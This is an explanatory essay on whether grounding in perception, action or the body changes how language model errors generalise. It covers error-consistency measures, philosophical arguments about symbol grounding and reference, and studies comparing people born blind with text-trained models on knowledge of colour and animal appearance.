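# Does grounding in perception and the body change how language model failures generalise?

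## What grounding means and how failures can be compared

Large language models are programs trained to continue text, most of it written by people. A child can learn the word "hot" by feeling the heat of a stove, but a model trained only on text learns it from the words that appear around it. Cognitive scientists and philosophers discuss this difference in terms of grounding, which here means a connection between a system's words or internal states and something outside language, such as perception, action or the state of a body. Models without grounding might make different mistakes from humans, and adding it might change those mistakes.

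Failure generalisation is the pattern by which a failure on one input predicts failures on other inputs. Suppose a person and a text-trained model both wrongly say that a certain sofa will fit up a certain staircase. The person may have misjudged the sofa's length, in which case she should go wrong again on tight fits and do well on roomy ones. The model may have answered "yes" because "yes" usually follows questions phrased that way in its training text, in which case its next mistake should depend much more on the phrasing than on the measurements. The two may therefore share no other errors. The term "failure generalisation" also covers experiments in which researchers deliberately train a failure into a model and look for where else it appears.

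### How models learn from text and from pictures

Training on text starts by cutting it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the model encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. After enough repetitions, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, even though training involves none of the objects that the words refer to.

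That stage is pretraining, and the models people talk to have been through several more. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open text models, lists supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference tuning (training on better and worse answers to the same request) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). Fine-tuning in general means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers call these later stages together post-training, and they use far less data than pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in a middle stage and 45 billion in post-training, less than one per cent of the pretraining amount.

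A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Usually a separate network, called an encoder, turns the image into tokens that the language model can process. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 does this. The encoder divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid of squares and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 squares. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces these to 256. Gemma 3 then converts them to the vector length its language model uses and puts them in the prompt alongside the question.

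Some newer models do without the encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that processes raw image patches with a single matrix multiplication. This step has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million in the encoder of the larger Gemma 4 models. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, uses a small four-layer network for the same job. When a developer adds vision to a finished text model, researchers can compare the model before and after the change, because both versions exist. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no text-only predecessor for such a comparison, because Google trained it from scratch on text, images and sound together.

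The leading public models of late 2026 all accept images as well as text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists image input for every current Claude model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images. Asking one of these models a question in words alone doesn't make it a text-only model, because images helped set its parameters. Comparing a text-only model with people now requires an older model or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download.

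### Kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding". Referential grounding is whatever makes a word or internal state be about a particular thing in the world, as "Paris" is about Paris. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to perception and movement, for example "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Relational grounding links words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". In communicative grounding, speakers work towards a shared understanding of what they have said. Epistemic grounding links words to a store of facts.

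A text-only model can have plenty of relational grounding, but that kind of grounding stays within language, so it falls outside the sense used here. Researchers disagree about whether reference requires the senses (Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it doesn't). We can study errors without settling this, because handling sofas might change which mistakes a system makes about sofas even if the word "sofa" already referred to them.

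"Outside language" also covers several things. One is perception. Another is action, which means moving something and finding out what happens, and robot models train on this. A third is the body's internal condition, such as hunger, temperature or fatigue, and sensing it is called interoception. A model trained on images gains at most a limited form of perception, because somebody else chose the pictures and the model can't walk around an object to see the back. If image training didn't change a model's errors about lifting heavy boxes, we would learn little from that about what practice at lifting would do.

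### Four ways to compare errors

An experimenter who gives a person and a model the same questions can compare how often each makes errors, on which questions, and of what kind, and how far those failures extend to other inputs.

Accuracy covers only how often. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that two systems can reach the same accuracy by very different strategies, and they propose a measure of whether the errors fall on the same items. They call it error consistency and write it κ, the Greek letter kappa. It starts from the share of items on which the two observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on many items by luck, so the measure subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

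κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If the two accuracies are a and b, and the errors are independent, both observers are right with probability ab and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The value of κ then depends on how many of their errors fall on the same items. If they share 12 of their 20 errors, both are wrong on 12 items, the person alone on 8, the model alone on 8, and neither on 72. They agree on 84 items, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5.

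| Errors shared, out of 20 each | Items on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent in every row. Sharing 4 errors counts for nothing, because two unrelated observers with these accuracies would share about 4 anyway. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the number a more intuitive reading. When the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the agreement seen. (It is noisy on small samples and awkward when accuracies differ widely, problems that belong with the image-recognition evidence.)

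A model's κ with people should be judged against the κ between people. In one experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people and image-recognition networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another at κ = 0.331. A standard network, ResNet-50, agreed with people at 0.068 and with a second network of brain-inspired design at 0.711. Although 0.33 looks low on a scale that runs to 1, a model that reached it with people on those pictures would match a person's pattern of errors about as closely as another person does.

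κ registers only right and wrong. Two observers may both miss the same blurred cat, one calling it a dog and the other a boat. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore measure misclassification agreement as well, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to the human-to-human level of misclassification agreement while their error consistency with people stayed below the human level. So the labels they gave in error were fairly human, and the images on which they gave them were less so.

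Failures can also be classified by the rule behind the wrong answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a short program, a few edits away from the correct one, that reproduced it exactly. They found one for about half of people's errors and about half of models' errors. One participant's answer matched a program that picked the rightmost object, which works for the first two examples but not the third. The correct rule picked the least common object. People and models both tended towards rules that were too simple or fitted only part of the evidence, though they could share that tendency and still fail on different puzzles.

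How far a failure spreads is the hardest of the four to measure, since measuring it requires inputs beyond the original test. In the worked example, the model made 8 errors that the person did not. These could be scattered across topics, or all 8 could concern liquids. κ is 0.5 either way, but we should expect trouble with the next question about liquids only in the second case. A high score can also hide a failure. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) tested an artificial agent in a toy grid world. The agent interpreted each single symbol accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld from it, a fault that tests on single symbols would not have revealed. Applying the standard rule of combination to the agent's own interpretations of the parts would have given the right result.

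Models can therefore differ on one of these measures without differing on another. For example, training on images could make a model more accurate without changing where its remaining errors occur. It could also change how harmful fine-tuning affects the model's behaviour outside the fine-tuning task, even if accuracy stays the same.

### A hypothesis that could fail

The hypothesis concerns two models that are identical except that one has also trained on perception, action or bodily state. It predicts that they will fail on different items, fail in different ways, or differ in how a failure in one place spreads to others. It is wrong if their patterns of failure match to within measurement error. A stronger version predicts that grounding moves the errors towards human ones, and this version is also wrong if the errors change without becoming more like people's. Text-only models allow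 a rougher test. On questions that people answer by drawing on their bodies, a text-only model should make mistakes that people don't, and every mistake it shares with people counts against the hypothesis.

No two real systems differ only in grounding, and people differ from models in almost every other way too. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for eighty years would reach about 0.9 billion, several thousand times less than the pretraining text of Olmo 3. That gap alone could explain an error that people make and the model doesn't. Adding images to a model normally means training it further, so any change afterwards may be due to the extra data, regardless of its content.

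The effect of model size can also be mistaken for an effect of grounding, because size can change which group of people a model's errors resemble even when grounding stays the same. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on cognitive tests. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other minds, the larger models' answers best matched those of higher-ability participants, while the smallest models' answers matched those of lower-ability participants, who were often younger.

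Post-training is harder to see from outside. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training changes how a model turns its internal representations into answers. LeGris and colleagues found that the amount of step-by-step reasoning before an answer predicted how far models oversimplified the grid puzzles. If a vision-language model and its text-only relative differ in post-training or in how much they reason before answering, their errors may differ for reasons unrelated to pictures.

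A text-only model has to be tested in words, which can affect how it compares with people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) presented matrix puzzles, in which the solver completes a three-by-three pattern, as pictures and as written symbols. People scored about 0.43 on the multiple-choice symbol version, against 0.81 for pictures in an earlier study. Models did better with symbols than with pictures. Only nine people took the symbol version and the earlier study used different puzzles, so the size of the gap means little, but a test in words can clearly put people at a disadvantage. Testing with images can cause problems too. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave models the same questions as text and as images of text. With images, calculation errors rose from 11.1 to 16.7 per cent of all errors, while the shares of factual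 recall and reasoning errors barely changed. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did worse at arithmetic because it had stopped writing out its working, and its average response fell from 618 characters to 32.

The best available way to address most of these problems is to compare matched models, two versions of one model that differ as nearly as possible only in image training. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three such pairs, none of them instruction-tuned, and gave both models in each pair the same text with no image. It compared the models' internal attention patterns with the eye movements and brain scans of 52 readers. In two of the pairs, the image-trained version better predicted where readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. It did not fit the brain scans better in any pair when the fit was averaged over the whole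 cortex. The eye-movement result has a confound, because in those two pairs the image-trained version had also gone through a further round of training that its partner had not. A stricter control would train the partner on an equal amount of extra text.

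## Arguments that words need contact with the world

The expectation that ungrounded models will make unusual mistakes grew out of arguments about meaning. Two of these shaped the debate: an older one about computer programs that manipulate symbols, and a newer one about language models.

### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a program could have meaning of their own, beyond the meaning people read into them. He meant symbol systems, programs that combine tokens by explicit rules. These rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, although an observer can interpret the tokens as being about something.

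Harnad began from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which Searle answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Harnad concluded that any meaning readers find in such answers comes from the readers.

He then added an example of his own. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language with nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would send you to more Chinese. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps possible, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, helped by a first language and by what they know of the world. Now suppose the dictionary is your only source for a *first* language. Harnad thought that impossible, and closer to the situation of a symbol system. The argument runs:

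1. A pure symbol system has only the shapes of its symbols and the rules for combining them.
2. Defining a symbol by means of other symbols leads only to more symbols.
3. Symbols have meaning of their own only if some of them connect to something that isn't a symbol.
4. So the symbols in a pure symbol system have no meaning of their own.

According to the argument, the system lacks meaning, including any link of its own between a word and the thing it refers to. The system can still perform well, since Searle's answers in his thought experiment are perfect.

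Harnad's remedy was to connect a basic stock of words to the senses. A learner who has seen enough horses acquires a detector for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" names whatever triggers that detector. The learner acquires a detector for stripes in the same way. Words can then define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and a learner who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. So most of a vocabulary can come from language alone, provided that the basic words are connected to the senses.

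Although Harnad didn't draw this conclusion, his account implies that if a learner's detector for stripes also responds to spots, she should make mistakes about zebras, tigers and anything else she has learned from definitions that use the word "stripes". Her mistakes may not follow the definitions so closely, though, because combining words can introduce faults of its own, as it did for the grid-world agent that Quigley and Maynard tested.

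Harnad thought neural networks could supply the missing detectors, so he didn't aim the argument at them. But a network trained only on text has nothing to build a horse detector from. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the old problem therefore returns, with vectors in place of symbols. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes a Turing test conducted entirely in words from one that also requires a robot's capacity to sense and act. A text-only model fails the robotic test because it can't pick out a horse in a field, but that failure doesn't show how well it will answer a written question about horses.

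### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar argument to language models (NLU is natural language understanding). They call any observable realisation of language its form, for example marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. When someone says "Open the window", i concerns an actual window, so it reaches outside language.

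Bender and Koller (2020) illustrate the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

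Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

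Their argument has these steps:

1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intentions, which concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't provide enough signal to learn the relation.
4. So a model trained only on form doesn't learn meaning.
5. Its use of language will eventually diverge from that of a speaker who has learned meaning, and a sensitive enough test will expose it.

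The octopus is supposed to fail at reference, because it couldn't pick out a coconut placed in front of it; at understanding, because it doesn't grasp what A wants; and at performance, because its advice about the bear is useless. Only the failure of performance would show up as an error in a written conversation.

It is also the least secure part of the argument. Bender and Koller expect divergence because people keep forming new intentions about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But the octopus in the story can generalise, at least by treating words from similar contexts as interchangeable, and nothing shows that generalising from text can't produce useful advice. The octopus may also fail the bear question simply because the castaways never mentioned bears, and a person who had never heard of bears would be stuck too.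 Someone who had only read about bears could still suggest something, leaving A to find the right stick. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, which may be right about reference but is much harder to believe about advice. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the catapult one, and in their retelling the castaways may never notice the octopus.

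A second thought experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty. A model trains on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Then someone shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. It should fail, because the question requires a link between words and pictures that its training never supplied. This is a convincing case for pairing text with images if the task involves images, but we can't infer from it how the pairing would affect answers to questions asked in words alone.

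Bender and Koller also discuss translation systems that researchers had built from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it could instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who always answers this way can keep the claim about meaning whatever a model does, but can no longer use it to predict errors.

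### Replies to the two arguments

Researchers have never agreed on whether words need contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that about half of the language-processing researchers polled in 2022 accepted that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on reference in the way the octopus story assumes. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion" is intelligible although no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by the objects it refers to. A stamp could be made of glass, exist only online, or be larger than a house for posting very large packages. People who know the word would recognise these as stamps without having considered them before, because a stamp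 is roughly what you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, which is its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Many of these relations can be learned from text. The octopus lacks some, including what a coconut looks like, but it can still have part of the meaning of "coconut".

Two objections concern how much of a conceptual role a model acquires. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual-role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to how thoughts combine and what follows from them, so placing "stamp" near "letter" in a vector space wouldn't be enough. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply even for logical words like "and", which suit it best because they don't refer to anything in the world. A third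 objection, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to determine which of them fits our world.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) dispute the claim that a model receives only form, without disputing the need for reference. They describe ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out a sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The tracks don't refer to anyone. They then describe Luke, a logic student whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is one mistaken sentence in an article. When Luke texts the same words to a friend, he says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. Although Luke has never met Peano and is wrong about him, his word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the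 name goes back to Peano himself.

The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words can refer too, even if it has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether it counts, but they think the ordinary way models converse is some evidence that it does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute the assumption that words must connect to the world through the senses. A stored sight or movement is another internal state, so we would still need to explain what makes *it* about anything. According to the theories they use, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing through a causal chain, and if selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex qualify because evolution selected them for detecting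 edges.

A text-only model's words could also refer to things in the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said, and a text-only model is connected to it in the same way. Training can give the model the function of representing the world correctly, for example when people rank its answers partly by truthfulness and developers reward the kind they prefer. By the same standard, neither images nor a robot body guarantees reference. CLIP, a vision-language model, trains by matching pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in that process that would give it this function. In a system called SayCan, a language model plans steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that multimodality (taking in more than one kind of data) and embodiment are neither necessary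 nor sufficient for referential grounding.

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, questions whether reference explains why models succeed, since they might succeed just as well without it. He calls referential grounding a myth. He argues that pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" connects the word to the speaker's current idea of cats, which keeps changing, and that no single sighting can cover every cat the word applies to. In his view, each expression gets its meaning from its relations to all the others in the language, and pointing only helps coordinate language with the world.

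The difficulty about rival networks also applies to this proposal. Havlík could answer that our body of language fits our world because people living in it produced the text, but that answer relies on the causal connection he wanted to do without. His question about success is harder to dismiss. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, is also unpersuaded by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Cojocariu agrees that reference is the relevant notion but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

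*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) accepts that reference can pass through language but objects to treating it as a single link between a word and a thing. We judge that people are referring to Paris by whether they can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, and recognise the city under another description. Rhee calls the whole collection of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and social uses a referential profile. People build theirs partly through perception and their bodies. A model's profile is derivative, because the world shapes what people do, which shapes what they write, and training turns the patterns in that writing into parameters.

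Rhee's account is easier to connect with errors than the other accounts because a profile has parts, and some can be present while others are missing. A model could have most of the profile for "sofa", including its price and its place in a living room, but lack the part needed to predict how it will move on a staircase. It might also have the right profile but recover the wrong one in context, as when it answers a question about Paris, Texas with facts about France. Rhee doesn't make these predictions, but they seem to follow from the account.

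### From reference to errors

Whether or not a language model's words refer, no particular pattern of errors follows. If the defenders of reference are right, its words can refer even when what it says is false. Luke's sentence, for example, could not be false about Peano unless his word referred to Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about prey animals, which often react to a predator that isn't there because a false alarm does less harm than missing a real predator. The animals' internal states still represent predators, however often they are wrong. If the sceptics are right, the model's answers could still be correct. Searle's answers in the Chinese Room contain no errors, though he doesn't understand Chinese.

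To predict a model's errors from this argument, we need a further premise, that the information text leaves out is also what limits human errors. The prediction could fail if text contains that information after all, if people don't rely on it, or if a model can avoid the errors in another way, such as by working through the measurements of a sofa and a staircase step by step. Predicting how failures *spread* requires the stronger premise that the missing information bears on many cases, so that a model without it fails on all of them.

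The best argument for the premise starts from what people don't write down. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as an example of how the distribution of words can differ from the distribution of things. Writers seldom mention that a dog has four legs because almost every dog does. Much of what people know about moving furniture probably goes unwritten for the same reason. Perception and action also correct people regardless of what they have said. If a woman misjudges a sofa, it hits the wall, and she will be more careful with the next wardrobe too. In pretraining, only the next word of the text corrects a text-only model.

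Coelho Mollo and Millière give some support to this view, though they deny that reference needs the senses. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime, and a model trained on recordings from millions of people. Like a text-only model, it would learn from other people's contact with the world and have none of its own. They still expect it to speak more convincingly than a text-only model, because sensory recordings contain more information about how the world is arranged and how human action changes it, but they describe the difference as a matter of degree. If they are right, the amount of information in the training data should affect errors even when what the words refer to stays the same.

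Evidence from children gives only limited support to the claim that words need contact with the world. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Since television has pictures, the experiment favours interaction over images, and it gives no reason to expect that adding photographs to a model's training would help. What children need may also be a poor guide to what language models need, because models learn grammar from passive exposure.

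The best argument against the premise is that people with bodies wrote the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also cite a mathematical result by Packard and colleagues, who showed that a one-dimensional record of a changing system can sometimes reveal the geometry of the many-dimensional system behind it. Text may be a record of that kind, and some studies have found the structure of colour and space in models trained on it. Even Bender and Koller concede that public program code could provide partial grounding, because it includes tests that state what output a given input should produce, and a learner might be able to interpret them. Ordinary writing contains similar records. For example, people may not write that sofas are rigid, but their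 complaints about sofas getting stuck on the stairs are evidence of it.

If text passes on what people perceive, it should also pass on their misperceptions. Anyone who accepts this argument should expect text-only models to share many human errors, as well as to avoid errors people wouldn't make.

The premise looks too strong as a general claim, because text can contain much of what people learn through their bodies. But the analogies with gravity and geometry show only that recovery is sometimes possible, not that the text contains enough for any particular question. The premise is most plausible where a constraint is obvious to anyone with a body, rarely written down, and essential to the answer. In those cases, a text-only model should fail on a whole group of related questions, and training on images should help only if the images show the constraint. A photograph shows a sofa's length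 but little about its weight. An experimenter would also have to check whether the model can state the constraint when asked directly. If it can, missing information is a poor explanation for the failure, and the fault lies in how the model uses what it has learned.

Most of the philosophers made no explicit predictions about errors, so several entries in the table are inferences from their positions.

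| Position | What a text-only model lacks | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Symbols with meaning of their own | Inability to identify objects; nothing specific in written answers |
| Bender and Koller | Meaning and understanding | Failures on new practical requests, however much text it has seen |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Some conceptual relations, such as appearance | Errors on questions that need those relations, fewer after training on images |
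| Mandelkern and Linzen | Possibly nothing that reference needs | No particular pattern |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Nothing that reference needs, given suitable training | No pattern from reference; fewer errors with richer information about the world |
| Havlík | Nothing essential to language | No special errors in conversation; possible trouble acting in the world |
| Rhee | Perceptual and bodily parts of a profile | Errors where a question needs those parts, or where the model recovers the wrong profile |
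| Text omits what bounds human error | Constraints that people rarely write down | Groups of related errors that people avoid |
| Text carries traces of perception | Only what left no trace in writing | Many of the same errors that people make |

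## Word meanings learned without a sense: people born blind and text-trained models

A person born blind learns what "yellow" and "sparkle" mean from how other people talk and write, while a text-only model learns only from writing. If missing perception causes characteristic errors, both should make some of the same ones. The comparison works best for colour, which no other sense can detect. It is weaker for most other properties, because a blind person can touch, hear, smell and move, and a text-only model cannot.

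### What people born blind know about appearance

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants read the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and sorted them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's shares with the sighted group's. They also correlated each person's piles with the sighted group's. They measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles with an index that rises when people use few words and agree on them.

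| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colours, even though sighted people described colour in a word or two. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed about colour most. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. This works for feathers, because birds have them, but not for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The disagreement about colour could also arise because sighted people talk less about it,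 although Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that they do.

The blind participants' errors fit this explanation. When the researchers asked whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30 per cent of blind participants chose fur for the elephant, 45 per cent for the rhino and 50 per cent for the hippo. Over 95 per cent of sighted participants chose skin for these animals. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants picked the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks have very fine scales, and 55 per cent of blind participants said they have scales, compared with 20 per cent of sighted participants.

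This failure generalises according to a rule we can identify. Someone who infers that an elephant has fur because it is a mammal should make the same mistake about other hairless mammals but not about birds. Blind participants were indeed no more likely than sighted ones to say that a bird had fur or skin.

People born blind also know a good deal about seeing. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier work by Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults drew the same distinctions among verbs. Both groups treated staring as intense and prolonged, peeking as brief, flashing as intense and intermittent, and glowing as faint and steady.

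But someone can know a fact about appearance without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups. According to Kim and colleagues, even blind people who correctly said that bananas are yellow gave colour less weight than sighted people did. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, blind participants who were asked to list the features of various things also gave fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted participants did.

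Brain scans may help explain why someone can know a colour without using that knowledge. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* summarises a review by Bi of studies that decoded colour knowledge from brain activity. The studies found colour knowledge derived from language in both blind and sighted people, but found colour knowledge derived from the senses only in sighted people. If Bi is right, a text-only model could acquire at most a counterpart of the language-derived form.

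But blindness is an imperfect control. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the occipital lobe, which sighted people use for vision, responds to language in people born blind. They may therefore get more out of the same sentences than sighted people do.

### How colour gets into text

Text contains more information about colour than it states explicitly. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed ratings from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, and added ratings from 130 sighted students. Participants rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Ratings varied more among the blind participants, but their average ratings closely resembled those of the sighted participants.

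The researchers then trained a simple model on fiction. It learned one vector per word from the words that appear nearby. To place blue between cold and hot, they took the direction from the vector for "cold" to the vector for "hot" and measured how far the vector for "blue" points the same way:

score = cos(hot − cold, blue)

A higher score means blue is closer to "hot". These scores predicted the human ratings, with a standardised effect of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people.

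To find out which sentences mattered, van Paridon and Lupyan deleted some and retrained the model. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "the fire was red hot", removed 1 per cent of the text and made no meaningful difference. They had also asked another 100 students for a word that connects each colour with each adjective, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Deleting the sentences that contained the most common answers removed 31 per cent of the text and weakened the predictions substantially. Another deletion removed 80 per cent and did less damage, so the amount of missing text doesn't explain this. The model could therefore place blue near cold without reading that blue is cold, because both words occur near "ice". *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that vectors trained on fiction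 predicted people's colour associations better than GPT-4 did.

These results support the view that text carries traces of perception. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues had already recovered part of the structure of colour similarity (for example, that red is closer to orange than to green) from language models trained on text. More recently, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 how strongly various concepts go with each of 71 colours, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. They describe GPT-4 as multimodal, though, so we can't tell from this result how much it learned from text.

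The same doubt applies to an experiment that gave blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 the same colour task. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Having many colours would help one object in each pair do its job, but would be irrelevant or distracting in the other. They describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but it may have been trained on images too and only restricted to text as input.

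Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59 with the same group. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. The differences between GPT-4's estimates within each pair correlated at 0.6 with blind people's differences and at 0.23 with sighted people's. This looks like the shared pattern we would expect from learners without sight, but 30 pairs are too few to be sure that the two correlations differ.

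Some of GPT-4's answers were unlike those of either blind or sighted people. It rated scrapbooking tape 4.75 standard deviations above its average for number of colours, compared with 0.5 for blind people and −0.57 for sighted people. Its explanations were also odd. It justified its answer about a manual by describing what "most I've seen" look like, whereas a blind participant reasoned that a manual would need one colour "to be easy to find among other booklets".

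Blind people's errors differ more clearly from language models' on simple facts about colour. According to Hauptman and colleagues, only half of the blind participants in one earlier study called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, presumably because some text in its training data says so. Smaller language models sometimes give "green" for bananas, because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Bender and Koller's example of four-legged dogs shows the same mismatch between text and the world. Blind people aren't misled in this way, and they make mistakes that GPT-4 avoids. A learner's errors therefore depend on how much text it has taken in and how it fills gaps in its knowledge, as well as on its lack of sight.

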